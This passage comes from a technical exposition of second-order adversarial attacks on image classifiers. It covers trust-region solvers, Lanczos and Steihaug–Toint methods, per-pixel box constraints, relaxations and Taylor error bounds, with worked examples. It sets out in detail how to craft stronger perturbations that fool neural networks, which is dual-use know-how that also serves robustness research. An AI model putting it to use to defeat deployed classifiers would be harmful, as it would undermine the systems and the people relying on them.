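With g = (0.5, 2), H = diag(−4, 0.1) and ε = 1, the first eigenvalue accounts for 97.6% of the total eigenvalue magnitude, so T = 0.8 keeps only that direction. The reduced problem gives δ = (−1, 0) and m = −2.50, while the full problem reaches about −2.93 at (−0.90, −0.43). If the second component of g were 4, the reduced attack would still give −2.50, but the plain gradient step would give −4.01. A second-order attack can therefore do worse than a first-order one because of its solver, even with an exact Hessian. The risk is greatest for small ε, because the gradient term shrinks in proportion to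 ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε².

The exact cross-entropy Hessian of a piecewise-linear network avoids this problem if the attacker keeps every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue. The gradient Jᵀ(p − e_y) then lies entirely in the span of those eigenvectors. A ten-class network has at most nine of them, so the attacker can solve the full problem exactly in at most nine dimensions.

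Sampling error in SmoothHess can hide the problem. For a linear score, the estimated Hessian has two false eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors span a plane that contains the gradient. Reflecting the noise removes these eigenvalues and the accidental protection they provide, so a more accurate Hessian estimate could produce a weaker attack.

#### One more basis vector

The attacker can add the part of the gradient outside the span of Q, r = g − QQᵀg, to the basis. Any step then splits into a part in the span of Q, a part along r and a remainder perpendicular to both. The remainder uses up some of the permitted length without changing the truncated model, so the attacker can drop it. This leaves a problem with k + 1 variables, whose solution minimises the truncated model exactly.

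The truncated model has slope ‖r‖ and no curvature along r, so the secular equation becomes

Σᵢ cᵢ²/(μᵢ + λ)² + ‖r‖²/λ² = ε²

where the sum runs over the k eigenvectors kept. As before, finding its root replaces the semidefinite programme outside the hard case. In the example, the root is λ ≈ 4.56 and the step is (−0.90, −0.44). Its value under the full model is within 0.001 of the optimum.

Inside the ball, the truncated and full models differ by at most ½|μ_out|ε², where μ_out is the largest discarded eigenvalue in absolute value. The corrected step is therefore at most |μ_out|ε² worse than the best one. This suggests choosing k by |μ_out| instead of by a share of the total. Suppose H has one eigenvalue of −40 and 3,000 of size 0.1. A share of 0.8 would require 2,321 eigenvectors. Keeping only the eigenvector for −40, plus the leftover gradient, gives a step at most 0.1ε² worse than the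 best one.

### Conjugate gradients

Computing eigenvectors first is often unnecessary. The Steihaug–Toint method, which Trond Steihaug and Philippe Toint developed independently in the early 1980s, adapts conjugate gradients to the ball and uses H only through products. It starts from δ = 0 with the residual r = g, which is the gradient of the model at δ, and the search direction p = −g. Each iteration then does the following:

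1. Compute Hp and the curvature κ = pᵀHp.
2. If κ ≤ 0, follow p from δ to the surface of the ball and stop there.
3. Otherwise set α = rᵀr/κ, which minimises the model along p. If δ + αp lies outside the ball, stop where the path crosses the surface.
4. Replace δ with δ + αp and r with r + αHp. Stop if r is close to zero.
5. Set β to the new rᵀr divided by the old one, and replace p with −r + βp.

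Step 5 makes each direction conjugate to the earlier ones (pᵢᵀHpⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j), so progress along one doesn't undo progress along another. While the curvature stays positive, δ gets longer at every iteration, so a path that leaves the ball would not come back. The method stores only a few vectors and needs one Hessian-vector product per iteration.

The exit in step 2 exploits negative curvature that the method happens to encounter. Suppose g = (0.6, 5.6) and H = diag(−2, 4), as in the earlier examples, but ε = 2. The first iteration stops inside the ball, at (−0.15, −1.42), where m = −4.03. The second direction is almost parallel to the first coordinate axis and has negative curvature, so the method follows it to the surface and reaches m = −6.49. The exact minimum is −7.68, which Steihaug–Toint misses because it stops as soon as it reaches the surface, without moving along it to the minimum.

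This early stop can be a serious weakness in an adversarial attack. The first direction is always −g, and if the curvature along it is negative, or if the ball is too small to contain the first minimum, the method returns the plain gradient step. With ε = 1, this happens in the example just given. It also happens for g = (0.5, 2) and H = diag(−4, 0.1), where the method reaches a model value of −2.13, while the minimum in the ball is −2.93.

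When an attack maximises the cross-entropy loss of a piecewise-linear network, Steihaug–Toint always stops at the first iteration, after one Hessian-vector product, and returns the same step as a gradient attack. This happens because the score being minimised has no positive curvature in any direction. Steihaug–Toint can return a different step only when the score curves upwards along the gradient and ε is large enough for the first minimum along the gradient to lie inside the ball.

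### The Lanczos method

After t products, the attacker knows how H acts on a whole set of directions, which make up the Krylov subspace

K_t = span{g, Hg, H²g, …, H^(t−1)g}

The conjugate gradient method follows one path through this subspace, whereas the Lanczos method minimises the model over the whole part of the subspace inside the ball.

It builds perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, starting with q₁ = g/‖g‖. To get the next one, it computes Hq_j, subtracts the components along q_j and q_{j−1}, and scales the remainder to length one. Because H is symmetric, the remainder is already perpendicular to all the earlier vectors, apart from rounding errors. In this basis, H becomes a t × t matrix T_t that is tridiagonal: its only nonzero entries are the curvatures q_jᵀHq_j on the diagonal and the lengths of the remainders on either side of it. The attacker then solves

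minimise ‖g‖y₁ + ½yᵀT_t y subject to ‖y‖₂ ≤ ε

and sets δ = y₁q₁ + … + y_t q_t. This is a small trust-region subproblem that the Moré–Sorensen algorithm can solve. Factorising a tridiagonal matrix takes time proportional to t, so almost all of the computation goes into the products.

With the same number of Hessian-vector products, the Lanczos step is at least as good as the Steihaug–Toint step, because both steps lie in the same subspace and the Lanczos step is the best one there. In the example with ε = 2, two products are enough to find the exact minimum of −7.68. Unlike eigenvector truncation, the Lanczos method always keeps the gradient, because the gradient is its first basis vector.

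Memory is rarely a problem. Twenty basis vectors for a 224 × 224 colour image hold about 3 million numbers, or 12 megabytes, while the full Hessian would take about 90 gigabytes. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less orthogonal, but with a few dozen vectors the attacker can easily correct this by subtracting from each new vector its components along the earlier ones.

The matrix-vector products must all come from a single symmetric matrix. Gradient differences on a ReLU network may not satisfy this, because each probe crosses different kinks. A Hessian estimated from a fixed set of SmoothHess samples is a single symmetric matrix, and multiplying vectors by it takes no further passes through the network.

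For the exact cross-entropy Hessian, the number of classes determines whether it is faster to compute the whole Jacobian J or to use the Lanczos method with Hessian-vector products. With ten classes, the Krylov subspace has at most nine dimensions, so nine products are enough outside the hard case. Those nine products take about as much computation as 18 to 27 gradients, whereas J takes only ten backward passes and can then be used to compute any product. With 1,000 classes, J takes 1,000 backward passes, while 20 Lanczos products take about as much computation as 40 to 60 gradients.

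#### How many products are enough?

Mathematicians had known for decades how fast Krylov methods converge when minimising convex quadratics or finding eigenvectors. In *Analysis of Krylov Subspace Solutions of Regularized Nonconvex Quadratic Problems*, Carmon and Duchi (2018) extended such guarantees to quadratics that may be indefinite.

Carmon and Duchi (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization*, give two bounds on the difference between m_t, the model value after t products, and the true minimum m*. Let μ₁ and μ_d be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H, λ the multiplier at the solution and c₁ the slope along the eigenvector v₁ of μ₁. One bound is

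m_t − m* ≤ 36·|m*|·exp(−4t/√κ), where κ = (μ_d + λ)/(μ₁ + λ)

Here κ is the condition number of the shifted matrix H + λI. The error falls exponentially once t exceeds roughly √κ. The other bound doesn't involve κ and is more useful when κ is very large. If μ₁ is negative, it states that

m_t − m* ≤ (μ_d − μ₁)ε²/(t − ½)² · [4 + ⅛log²(4‖g‖²/c₁²)]

Neither bound contains the number of dimensions d.

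A small ε makes the problem easier. The secular equation implies that μ₁ + λ is at least |c₁|/ε, so κ is at most 1 + (μ_d − μ₁)ε/|c₁|. Suppose the eigenvalues span a range of 200, ε is 0.5 and the slope along v₁ is 2. Then κ is at most 51, and 15 Hessian-vector products are enough to get within 1% of the model's best possible decrease, whatever the size of the image.

Carmon and Duchi also tested the method on random problems with a million variables, using 5,000 problems for each of three condition numbers up to a million. About 20 products were enough to get within 10% of the optimum even on the worst problems, and 100 got within 1%. These problems had a cubic penalty instead of a ball constraint. They prove that the Krylov error for the cubic problem is never larger than for the equivalent ball problem, so an attacker may need somewhat more products with a ball constraint.

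### When the gradient misses the negative curvature

If c₁ is exactly zero, every vector in the Krylov subspace is perpendicular to v₁, and neither method can find that direction. In the earlier hard-case example, with g = (0, 3), H = diag(−2, 4) and ε = 1, Hg is parallel to g, so both methods stop at the saddle (0, −0.75). The model value there is −1.125, while the minimum is −1.75.

If the gradient g has no component along v₁, the attacker can almost surely give it one by replacing g with g + σu, where u is a random unit vector and σ is small. Inside the ball, this changes the model's value by at most σε, so an exact solution of the new problem is at most 2σε worse than the best solution of the original. The new component is tiny, typically about σ/√d, but the second bound depends on it only logarithmically.

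If g in the example is changed to (0.01, 3), Lanczos gets very close to −1.75 with two Hessian-vector products. Steihaug–Toint now encounters the negative curvature at its second iteration, but by then it has moved to (−0.0025, −0.75), so it reaches only about −1.56.

Carmon and Duchi propose another remedy, which leaves g alone and adds the random vector to the basis. The attacker searches the combined span of g, Hg, … and u, Hu, …, using a version of Lanczos that works on both sequences at once. With probability at least 1 − γ, the model value after 2t products, t for each sequence, satisfies

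m_(2t) − m* ≤ (μ_d − μ₁)ε²/t² · [4 + ½log²(4d/γ²)]

even in the hard case. The dimension now appears, but only inside the logarithm. For γ = 0.01, going from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224 × 224 colour image multiplies d by 49 and the number of products in this guarantee by only about 1.2.

Each remedy has a drawback. In experiments on hard-case problems, Carmon and Duchi found that changing the gradient could be faster for a given target accuracy, but the error stopped falling at a level that depended on σ. With a very small σ, the solver could stall long enough to seem converged. With the enlarged basis, the error kept falling, but half of the products go to the random vector, so this method takes nearly twice as long on problems that can be solved without it.

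### Projected gradient steps on the model

The simplest iterative solver applies PGD to the quadratic model instead of the network:

δ ← Π(δ − η(g + Hδ))

where Π is the projection onto the ball. Carmon and Duchi prove that this converges to the global minimum, with the model value never rising, if c₁ isn't zero, η is at most 1/‖H‖ and the starting point is zero or lies in the direction of −g.

Starting at δ = 0 keeps the method away from the worse local minimum. With η this small, each coordinate of δ along the eigenvectors keeps the opposite sign to the corresponding coordinate of g. Only the global minimum has the opposite sign to g along v₁. For g = (−1, −1), H = diag(4, −4) and ε = 1, the coordinate along v₁ is the second one. It starts at zero, becomes positive and stays positive, so the iteration can't reach the local minimum near (0.14, −0.99). Random starts, which help PGD explore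 a network's loss, remove this guarantee.

The proof gives no rate of convergence for the ball problem. For the version with a cubic penalty, Carmon and Duchi show that the number of gradient steps grows roughly in proportion to κ, compared with √κ for Krylov methods. In their tests with 1,000 variables, gradient descent on poorly conditioned problems stalled near saddle points before moving on. The model's gradient became small and then grew again, so an attacker who stops when the gradient is small may stop too early.

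A projected gradient step on the quadratic model is a poor choice if each product Hδ requires new passes through the network. Ordinary PGD computes the true gradient at the new point with less computation, and Lanczos finds a step at least as good with the same number of products. Projected gradient on the model makes more sense when H is already in memory and the attacker wants a very simple method.

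### When the gradient is zero

If g = 0, the solution is a step of length ε along v₁, in either direction. Power iteration can find v₁ using only matrix-vector products. It starts from a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by a matrix and rescales it to length one, until the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value dominates.

Power iteration on H itself can find the wrong direction. For H = diag(4, −2), it converges to the first coordinate axis, along which the score rises fastest. Multiplying by I − H/b instead fixes this, where b is at least the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and its largest one belongs to v₁. With b = 4, it is diag(0, 1.5), and a single multiplication gives the right axis. Lanczos, started from a random vector, solves the same problem and usually needs far fewer matrix-vector products.

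#### The Fisher-information attack

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, built an attack on this eigenvector problem. They look for the change that moves the network's output probabilities furthest, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(δ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(x) log[pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + δ)]

The divergence is zero when δ = 0 and can never be negative, so its gradient at δ = 0 vanishes. Its second-order approximation is ½δᵀGδ, where G is the Fisher information matrix

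G = Σᵢ pᵢgᵢgᵢᵀ

and gᵢ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class i. The best step under this approximation follows the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue.

Substituting gᵢ = Jᵀ(p − eᵢ) gives G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, the Gauss–Newton term of the cross-entropy Hessian. For a piecewise-linear network, G is the whole Hessian. G has no negative eigenvalues, so power iteration finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue without a shift.

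The attack starts from a random unit vector δ and repeatedly replaces it with Σᵢ pᵢ(gᵢᵀδ)gᵢ, rescaled to length one, so it never forms the matrix G. The resulting eigenvector and its negative have the same value under the quadratic, so the attack tries one and reverses it if the loss for the correct class hasn't risen. Both directions may raise the loss, in which case the attack may keep the weaker one. Evaluating both and keeping the better one would take only one more forward pass.

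The loss itself usually has a nonzero gradient, but the attack uses it only indirectly, to choose the sign of the step. This matters most when ε is small. In the earlier example with loss gradient (1, 1) and loss Hessian diag(4, 1), a step of length 1 along the leading eigenvector raises the quadratic model of the loss by 3.00, compared with 2.66 for the gradient step and 3.12 for the best step. At length 0.1, the eigenvector step raises it by 0.120 and the gradient step by 0.154. With two classes, G has rank one along the loss gradient, so the attack always moves along the gradient line.

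Zhao and colleagues compared how many seconds each solver took to produce an attack. The sampled versions draw classes at random according to the network's predicted probabilities, with about one draw for every five classes, instead of summing over every class.

| Solver | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full eigendecomposition | 1.49 | intractable |
| Lanczos | 0.30 | 58.63 |
| Power iteration | 0.28 | 47.79 |
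| Lanczos, sampled classes | 0.15 | 7.23 |
| Power iteration, sampled classes | 0.25 | 3.15 |

They used sampling only in their ImageNet attacks and report that it didn't make the attacks less effective. For confident predictions, this may be because the sampled attack is often the same as a gradient attack. If the predicted class has probability 0.999, there is an 82% chance that all 200 draws in an iteration are that class. The estimate of G then contains only that class's loss gradient, and the iteration returns the gradient direction. The exact eigenvector is usually close to that direction when the remaining probability is spread over many classes.

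The product Gδ can be computed without summing over classes, because it equals JᵀA(Jδ), with A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. A forward-mode pass, which carries the derivative along δ through the network, gives Jδ. Multiplying by A takes one pass over the class probabilities, and a single backward pass applies Jᵀ. The number of network passes therefore doesn't depend on the number of classes.

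## What changes when the limit is per pixel?

The exact Euclidean solution depends on the symmetry of the ball. Rotating the coordinates to line up with the eigenvectors of H splits the quadratic into d one-variable terms and leaves the ball unchanged, so a single multiplier λ is enough. A per-pixel limit replaces the ball with a box, and the same rotation tilts the box, so each limit |δᵢ| ≤ ε then involves every rotated coordinate.

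In the original coordinates, each pixel has its own limit and therefore its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, which is zero unless |δᵢ| = ε. With these multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix D, the first-order condition is

(H + D)δ = −g

A point that satisfies this condition is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where no direction into the box has a downhill slope. If H + D is also PSD, δ is a global minimum, by the same argument as for the ball. But the global minimum over a box doesn't always pass this test, so suitable multipliers may not exist.

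The difficulty comes from interactions between pixels. If H is diagonal, the attacker can minimise gᵢδᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢδᵢ² for each pixel separately, even where Hᵢᵢ is negative.

### A two-pixel example

Let g = (0.1, 0.3), and let H have zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. We measure changes in units of the limit, so ε = 1. The model is m(δ) = 0.1δ₁ + 0.3δ₂ + δ₁δ₂, and H has eigenvalues 1 and −1.

The sign-of-gradient step (−1, −1) minimises the linear part, lowering it by 0.4, but the product δ₁δ₂ adds 1, so the model's value rises to 0.6. The corner (1, −1) gives −1.2. Its multipliers are 0.9 and 1.3, and H + D has only positive eigenvalues, which proves that this corner is the global minimum.

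The corner (−1, 1) is a second local minimum, with m = −0.8. The model's gradient there is (1.1, −0.7), so a downhill step would push both pixels past their limits, and projection would return it to the same corner. With small steps, projected gradient descent ends at this corner from any start where δ₁ − δ₂ is below −0.2, a region that covers about 40% of the box.

With g = (1, 1) and the same H, the PSD test fails at every global minimum. The model equals (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) − 1, so its minimum is −1, reached at every point on the edges δ₁ = −1 and δ₂ = −1. H + D has a negative eigenvalue at each of these points.

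### How hard is the box problem?

*On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) notes that minimising a quadratic over a box takes polynomial time when H is PSD, but is NP-hard when H is indefinite or negative semi-definite. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would prove P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

A short construction shows why. Take positive whole numbers a₁, …, a_d, set ε = 1 and minimise

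m(δ) = (aᵀδ)² − ‖δ‖²

The value can't go below −d. It reaches −d only if every δᵢ is 1 or −1 and aᵀδ = 0, which means the signs split the entries of a into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is a classic NP-hard problem, so minimising m is NP-hard too.

This Hessian, 2(aaᵀ − I), has d − 1 negative eigenvalues. *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard* (Pardalos and Vavasis, 1991) proves that a single one can make the problem NP-hard, but it allows general linear constraints, not just a limit on each variable. Over a box, whether one negative eigenvalue makes the problem hard depends on the rest of the Hessian. *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints* (Hladík, Černý and Rada, 2019) proves that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the rank of H is fixed, so it is easy when H has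 one negative eigenvalue and the rest are zero.

The problem is hard again when H has one negative eigenvalue and many positive ones. Extra bounded variables can turn the linear inequalities into equations, and the linear constraints can then move into the objective as a large penalty M‖Aδ − b‖². The penalty adds only positive curvature, so H still has at most one negative eigenvalue.

These results concern exact solutions in the worst case, but an attacker can use an approximate solution. When the Hessian has one negative eigenvalue μ, with unit eigenvector v, *On minimization of a quadratic function with one negative eigenvalue* (Minarchenko and Khamisov, 2020) cuts the feasible set into slices along the concave direction v and solves a convex approximation on each slice.

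Replacing the concave term with a straight line on a slice of width h introduces an error of at most |μ|h²/8. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255 and μ = −200, 55 slices are enough to get within 0.1 of the optimum. With several negative eigenvalues, the attacker has to slice in several directions, and the total number of slices is the product of the numbers in each direction.

Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) note in *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* that even checking whether a given point of the box is a local minimum is NP-hard. They prove that computing an exact KKT point is complete for CLS, a class of search problems that always have a solution but probably no polynomial-time algorithm. An approximate KKT point is much easier to find, because a known algorithm can compute one to accuracy τ in time that grows only slightly faster than 1/τ.

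### Choosing signs

If no diagonal entry of H is positive, some corner of the box is optimal. Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along pixel i, so the model is linear or bends downwards along every pixel. The attacker can therefore move any pixel to one of its two limits without raising the model's value, and can repeat this for each pixel until they reach a corner. A negative semi-definite H always meets the condition, and so does the two-pixel Hessian, although it is indefinite.

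Writing δ = εs, where every sᵢ is 1 or −1, turns the attack into a choice of signs:

minimise ε·gᵀs + ½ε²·sᵀHs

This includes the maximum-cut problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest total weight. Let each pixel be a node and Hᵢⱼ be the weight of the edge between pixels i and j, and set g = 0 and ε = 1. Then ½sᵀHs equals a constant minus twice the weight of the cut, so the best attack is the maximum cut.

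An attack that maximises the cross-entropy loss of a piecewise-linear network has a negative semi-definite H, so some corner is optimal. It also has low rank, which helps when there are very few classes:

- With two classes, g and H both act along the gradient of the margin, and the sign-of-gradient step is exactly optimal for the quadratic model.
- With three classes, the model depends on only two combinations of the pixel changes. They map the box to a polygon with at most 2d corners, or 6,144 for CIFAR-10. The attacker can list these corners by sorting the pixels by angle and then try them all.
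- With ten classes, the same approach leaves about 4 × 10²³ candidates. That is polynomial in d, but far too many to try.

### Semidefinite relaxation and random rounding

For a negative semi-definite H and g = 0, set B = −H, which is PSD, and maximise sᵀBs over signs. The relaxation replaces ssᵀ with a free PSD matrix X that has ones on its diagonal. The attack then takes three steps:

1. Find the X that maximises tr(BX), which is a convex problem.
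2. Draw a random vector ξ from N(0, X).
3. Set δᵢ to ε if ξᵢ is positive and to −ε otherwise.

Yurii Nesterov proved in the late 1990s that the average value of sᵀBs after rounding is at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the maximum. *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives a short proof. The average of sᵢsⱼ is (2/π)·arcsin(Xᵢⱼ). Applying arcsin to every entry of X and subtracting X leaves a PSD matrix, so the average of sᵀBs is at least (2/π)·tr(BX). And tr(BX) is at least the maximum, because every choice of signs gives a permitted X.

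The guarantee rises to 0.878 for maximum cut with non-negative weights. It also exceeds 2/π when X has low rank. For rank two, the constants in *Improving the constant in Nesterov's π/2-theorem* (2021) imply a guarantee of about 0.81. In practice, the attacker draws many random vectors and keeps the best result.

The 2/π guarantee requires H to be negative semi-definite, the gradient to be zero and the limits to be symmetric around zero. The attacker can still include a gradient by adding one more sign s₀, replacing gᵀs with s₀gᵀs and multiplying the rounded signs by s₀ at the end. The enlarged matrix becomes PSD only after adding a constant c to the objective, so the guarantee weakens to

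average decrease ≥ (2/π)·(best decrease) − (1 − 2/π)·c

For the cross-entropy attack on a piecewise-linear network, c = (1 − p_y)/(2p_y) is large enough. At p_y = 0.9, the attacker loses at most about 0.02 on top of the factor 2/π. The 0.02 loss is negligible for a strong attack, but it can exceed the whole decrease when ε is tiny.

For an indefinite H, subtracting a large enough multiple of the identity makes the matrix negative semi-definite and changes the model by the same constant at every corner. That constant grows with d, so the resulting guarantee is usually useless. The relaxation can still work well. For the two-pixel example it gives exactly −1.2. With g = (1, 1), it gives −1.5, which no attack can reach, but rounding always returns a corner with the true minimum of −1.

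*SOAR* (2020), a defence based on the quadratic model, rejects the relaxation because it needs the exact Hessian and is too slow for a training loop. An attacker with one image and more time has less reason to reject it.

### Practical solvers

**Coordinate descent** changes one pixel at a time and minimises the model exactly over that pixel. Let r be the slope at δᵢ = 0 with the other pixels held fixed. If Hᵢᵢ is positive, the best δᵢ is −r/Hᵢᵢ, clipped to the limits. Otherwise, it is −ε·sign(r). With H in memory, updating the gradient after each change takes only d multiplications. The model's value never rises, and when the method stops, no change to a single pixel can lower it.

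That doesn't rule out an improvement from changing two pixels at once. From the sign-of-gradient corner (−1, −1) in the example, changing the first pixel leads to the optimum at (1, −1), while changing the second leads to (−1, 1), where the method gets stuck. Choosing the pixel with the largest improvement reaches the optimum here, but not always.

The search may also need too many changes. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, observe that flipping signs finishes in polynomial time if H has a zero diagonal and all coefficients are moderately sized integers. But they prove that finding a KKT point is CLS-complete once square terms are allowed, even with coefficients this small. An attacker can avoid very long runs by ignoring any change that lowers the model's value by less than a small threshold.

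**Frank–Wolfe** finds the corner that minimises the linearised model, −ε·sign(g + Hδ), and moves from δ towards it by the fraction of the distance that minimises the quadratic model. Each iteration takes one Hessian-vector product. If H is negative semi-definite, moving the whole distance is always optimal, so the method repeats the sign-of-gradient step on the quadratic model. Each such step lowers the quadratic model by at least the decrease that the linearised model predicts. After t steps, the smallest predicted decrease is therefore at most the total possible decrease divided by t. A predicted decrease of zero means that δ is a KKT point.

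In the two-pixel example, Frank–Wolfe starts at zero, goes a fifth of the way to (−1, −1), and then jumps to the optimum. In general, though, it isn't guaranteed to avoid a worse corner.

**Projected gradient steps** on the model also lead to KKT points if the step size is at most 1/‖H‖, but they can miss improvements that coordinate descent finds. For one pixel with g = 0.1, H = −1 and ε = 1, the model's value is −0.6 at δ = −1 and −0.4 at δ = 1. Gradient steps from δ = 0.5 stop at δ = 1, the worse end, while coordinate descent compares both ends. Random restarts help when the best point has a large region of attraction. In the two-pixel example, five random starts all end at the worse corner about 1% of the time. In thousands of dimensions, the attacker doesn't know the size of that region, so no set number of restarts guarantees finding the best point.

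The exact solver works again if a Euclidean ball replaces the box. A ball of radius ε fits inside the box, so its solution is a valid attack. A ball of radius ε√d encloses the box, so its minimum is a lower bound on the box's minimum. In the example, the minimum is −0.66 over the smaller ball and −1.22 over the larger one, compared with −1.2 over the box. Taking the signs of the larger ball's solution, (0.90, −1.09), recovers the box's optimum in this case.

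For CIFAR-10, however, the radii differ by a factor of √3072 ≈ 55. The best decrease in the larger ball is about 55 times that in the smaller one if the slope dominates, and 3,072 times if negative curvature does. The best step in the smaller ball is therefore guaranteed to achieve only 1/d of the best decrease in the box. *SOAR* replaces the per-pixel limit with a Euclidean one and acknowledges that the resulting bound is loose, because the box's share of the ball's volume shrinks towards zero as d grows.

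Branch and bound can provide a proven optimum when the attacker needs one. *Fix and Bound* (Locatelli, Piccialli and Sudoso, 2022) divides the box into smaller parts, uses semidefinite bounds to discard some of them, and fixes variables to shrink the remaining problems. The running time can still grow exponentially with d.

### How much can curvature contribute?

An operator norm of the Hessian limits the quadratic term without solving the attack. Mustafa and colleagues use the norm ‖H‖_{p→q}, the largest q-norm of Hv over all v with p-norm one, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hölder's inequality then gives

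½|δᵀHδ| ≤ ½‖δ‖_p‖Hδ‖_q ≤ ½ε²‖H‖_{p→q}

For a Euclidean limit, p = q = 2 and the norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. For a per-pixel limit, p = ∞ and q = 1, so the norm is the largest value of ‖Hs‖₁ over all sign vectors s. Mustafa and colleagues prove a lower bound on the size of a successful attack. The bound also holds under the per-pixel limit, with ‖g‖₁ replacing the Euclidean length of the gradient and the new norm measuring curvature.

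The choice of norm changes which curvature matters most. Suppose H has an eigenvalue of −100 along a single CIFAR-10 pixel and another of −1 along a direction spread equally over all the other pixels. Under a Euclidean limit of ε, a step along the single pixel can lower the quadratic term by 50ε², compared with only 0.5ε² for a step along the spread direction. Under a per-pixel limit of ε, the first figure stays the same but the second rises to about 1,536ε².

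The per-pixel bound is tight when all the eigenvalues have the same sign, but it can be loose for an indefinite H. For H = diag(1, −1), the norm is 2, so the bound is 2ε², but |δᵀHδ| never exceeds ε² inside the box. Computing the norm is also as hard as choosing the best signs. The same difficulty arises in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) in the search for the worst second-order effect of small rounding errors.

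Mustafa and colleagues estimate their norm with ten steps of gradient ascent on v. This can underestimate the norm, so the estimate is better suited to a training penalty than to a proof of robustness.

### The valid pixel range

To keep each pixel value valid, δᵢ must lie between −xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. Under a per-pixel limit, the allowed region is still a box, with lower limit max(−ε, −xᵢ) and upper limit min(ε, 1 − xᵢ). Coordinate descent, Frank–Wolfe and projected gradients work as before with the new limits. For a linear model, clipping the sign-of-gradient step to these limits still gives the exact solution, because each pixel can be optimised separately.

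When the model includes a Hessian, clipping its optimum to the valid pixel range can make the attack much weaker. In the two-pixel example, suppose the first pixel is already at its maximum, so δ₁ can't be positive. Clipping the old optimum (1, −1) gives (0, −1), where m is only −0.3. The best valid change is now (−1, 1), with m = −0.8, although this corner was worse than (1, −1) before the restriction. Gradient steps from the clipped point don't reach it, because (0, −1) is a local minimum.

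Clipping can even make an attack counterproductive. If the first pixel can't go down, clipping turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which raises the model's value to +0.3. The change to the second pixel goes against that pixel's own slope and lowers the value only when combined with the change to the first.

The pixel range adds box constraints to a Euclidean attack too. Clipping moves coordinates of δ towards zero, so it never makes δ longer, but it leaves part of the length limit ε unused. On a black image, for example, no pixel can go down, so clipping removes every negative entry of a gradient step. If those entries make up half of the step's squared length, clipping halves the decrease predicted by a linear model. Scaling the remaining changes back up to length ε multiplies the predicted decrease by √2, provided no pixel exceeds its upper limit.

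For a first-order attack, the ball and the pixel range are easy to combine. The permitted point nearest to any y has coordinates yᵢ/(1 + λ), clipped to the pixel range, where λ ≥ 0 is the smallest value that brings the length within ε. To use the Hessian, an attacker can apply this projection after each gradient step on the quadratic model. The attacker can also solve the ball problem, fix the pixels that leave their range at the nearest valid value, and solve again for the others within the remaining length. The second solve accounts for the fixed pixels, which simple clipping doesn't, but fixing the wrong pixels can still give a weaker attack.

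## How can an attacker tell whether the quadratic model is accurate?

A solver minimises the quadratic model, but the attacker wants to lower the network's actual score, and the model and the score can differ a lot even a short distance from x. The attacker can limit this difference in advance with a bound on how fast the Hessian changes, and can measure it by evaluating the score after each step. For some smooth networks, the attacker can also prove that no other allowed change to x lowers the score further.

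### The Taylor error bound

Suppose the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance, as in the discussion of cubic regularisation. The exact error of the quadratic model is

f(x + δ) − f(x) − m(δ) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(x + tδ) − H(x)]δ dt

The matrix in brackets has norm at most ρt‖δ‖, and the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6. This gives

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − m(δ)| ≤ ρ‖δ‖³/6

If f is three times differentiable, ρ is its largest third derivative in any direction. For a ReLU network, the bound holds only within one linear region.

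Halving the length of δ divides this bound by eight, but the curvature term by only four and the slope term by only two. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) uses the corresponding bound on the linear model's error, ½L‖δ‖², where L is the largest absolute curvature. The quadratic model has the smaller bound when ‖δ‖ is below 3L/ρ. Beyond that length, adding the Hessian can make the prediction worse.

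The bound also limits how much an attacker can lose by minimising the model instead of the actual score. The model is off by at most ρε³/6 at both its own minimiser and the best possible attack, so the minimiser's actual score is at most ρε³/3 above the best possible score. There is little point in minimising the model much more accurately than that.

### A wrong model can mislead an exact solver

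A solver looks for the point where the model is lowest, and the model may be badly wrong there. In the earlier example, g = (−1, −1), H = diag(4, −4) and ε = 1. Adding 3δ₂⁴ to the true score leaves g and H at x unchanged, but the true score's curvature along δ₂ now goes from negative to positive as δ₂ grows.

| Change | Predicted by the model | Actual change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimiser, length 1 | −3.06 | −0.13 |
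| Gradient step, length 1 | −1.41 | −0.66 |
| Exact minimiser, length 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.88 |

The exact solution does worse than the plain gradient step, even though it makes full use of the negative curvature. Solving the same model in a ball of half the radius gives a better attack than either. The best possible change, near (0.25, 0.68), lowers the score by 1.09.

The quadratic model can also misjudge how much the loss will change but still give the right direction for the step. Suppose a two-class network has linear logits and a margin of 5, and a step lowers the margin by 10. The model predicts that the cross-entropy loss will rise by 0.40, but it actually rises by 5. This error doesn't weaken the attack, because with two classes the best step of a given Euclidean length follows the gradient. The error bound is about 16 here, so it would not have shown the attacker that the step was reliable.

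### The trust-region attack

Attackers rarely know ρ, but they can compare the predicted change with the actual one. Yao and colleagues built their 2018 trust-region attack on this comparison. It looks for a small change that flips the label, and it chooses the length of each step as it goes:

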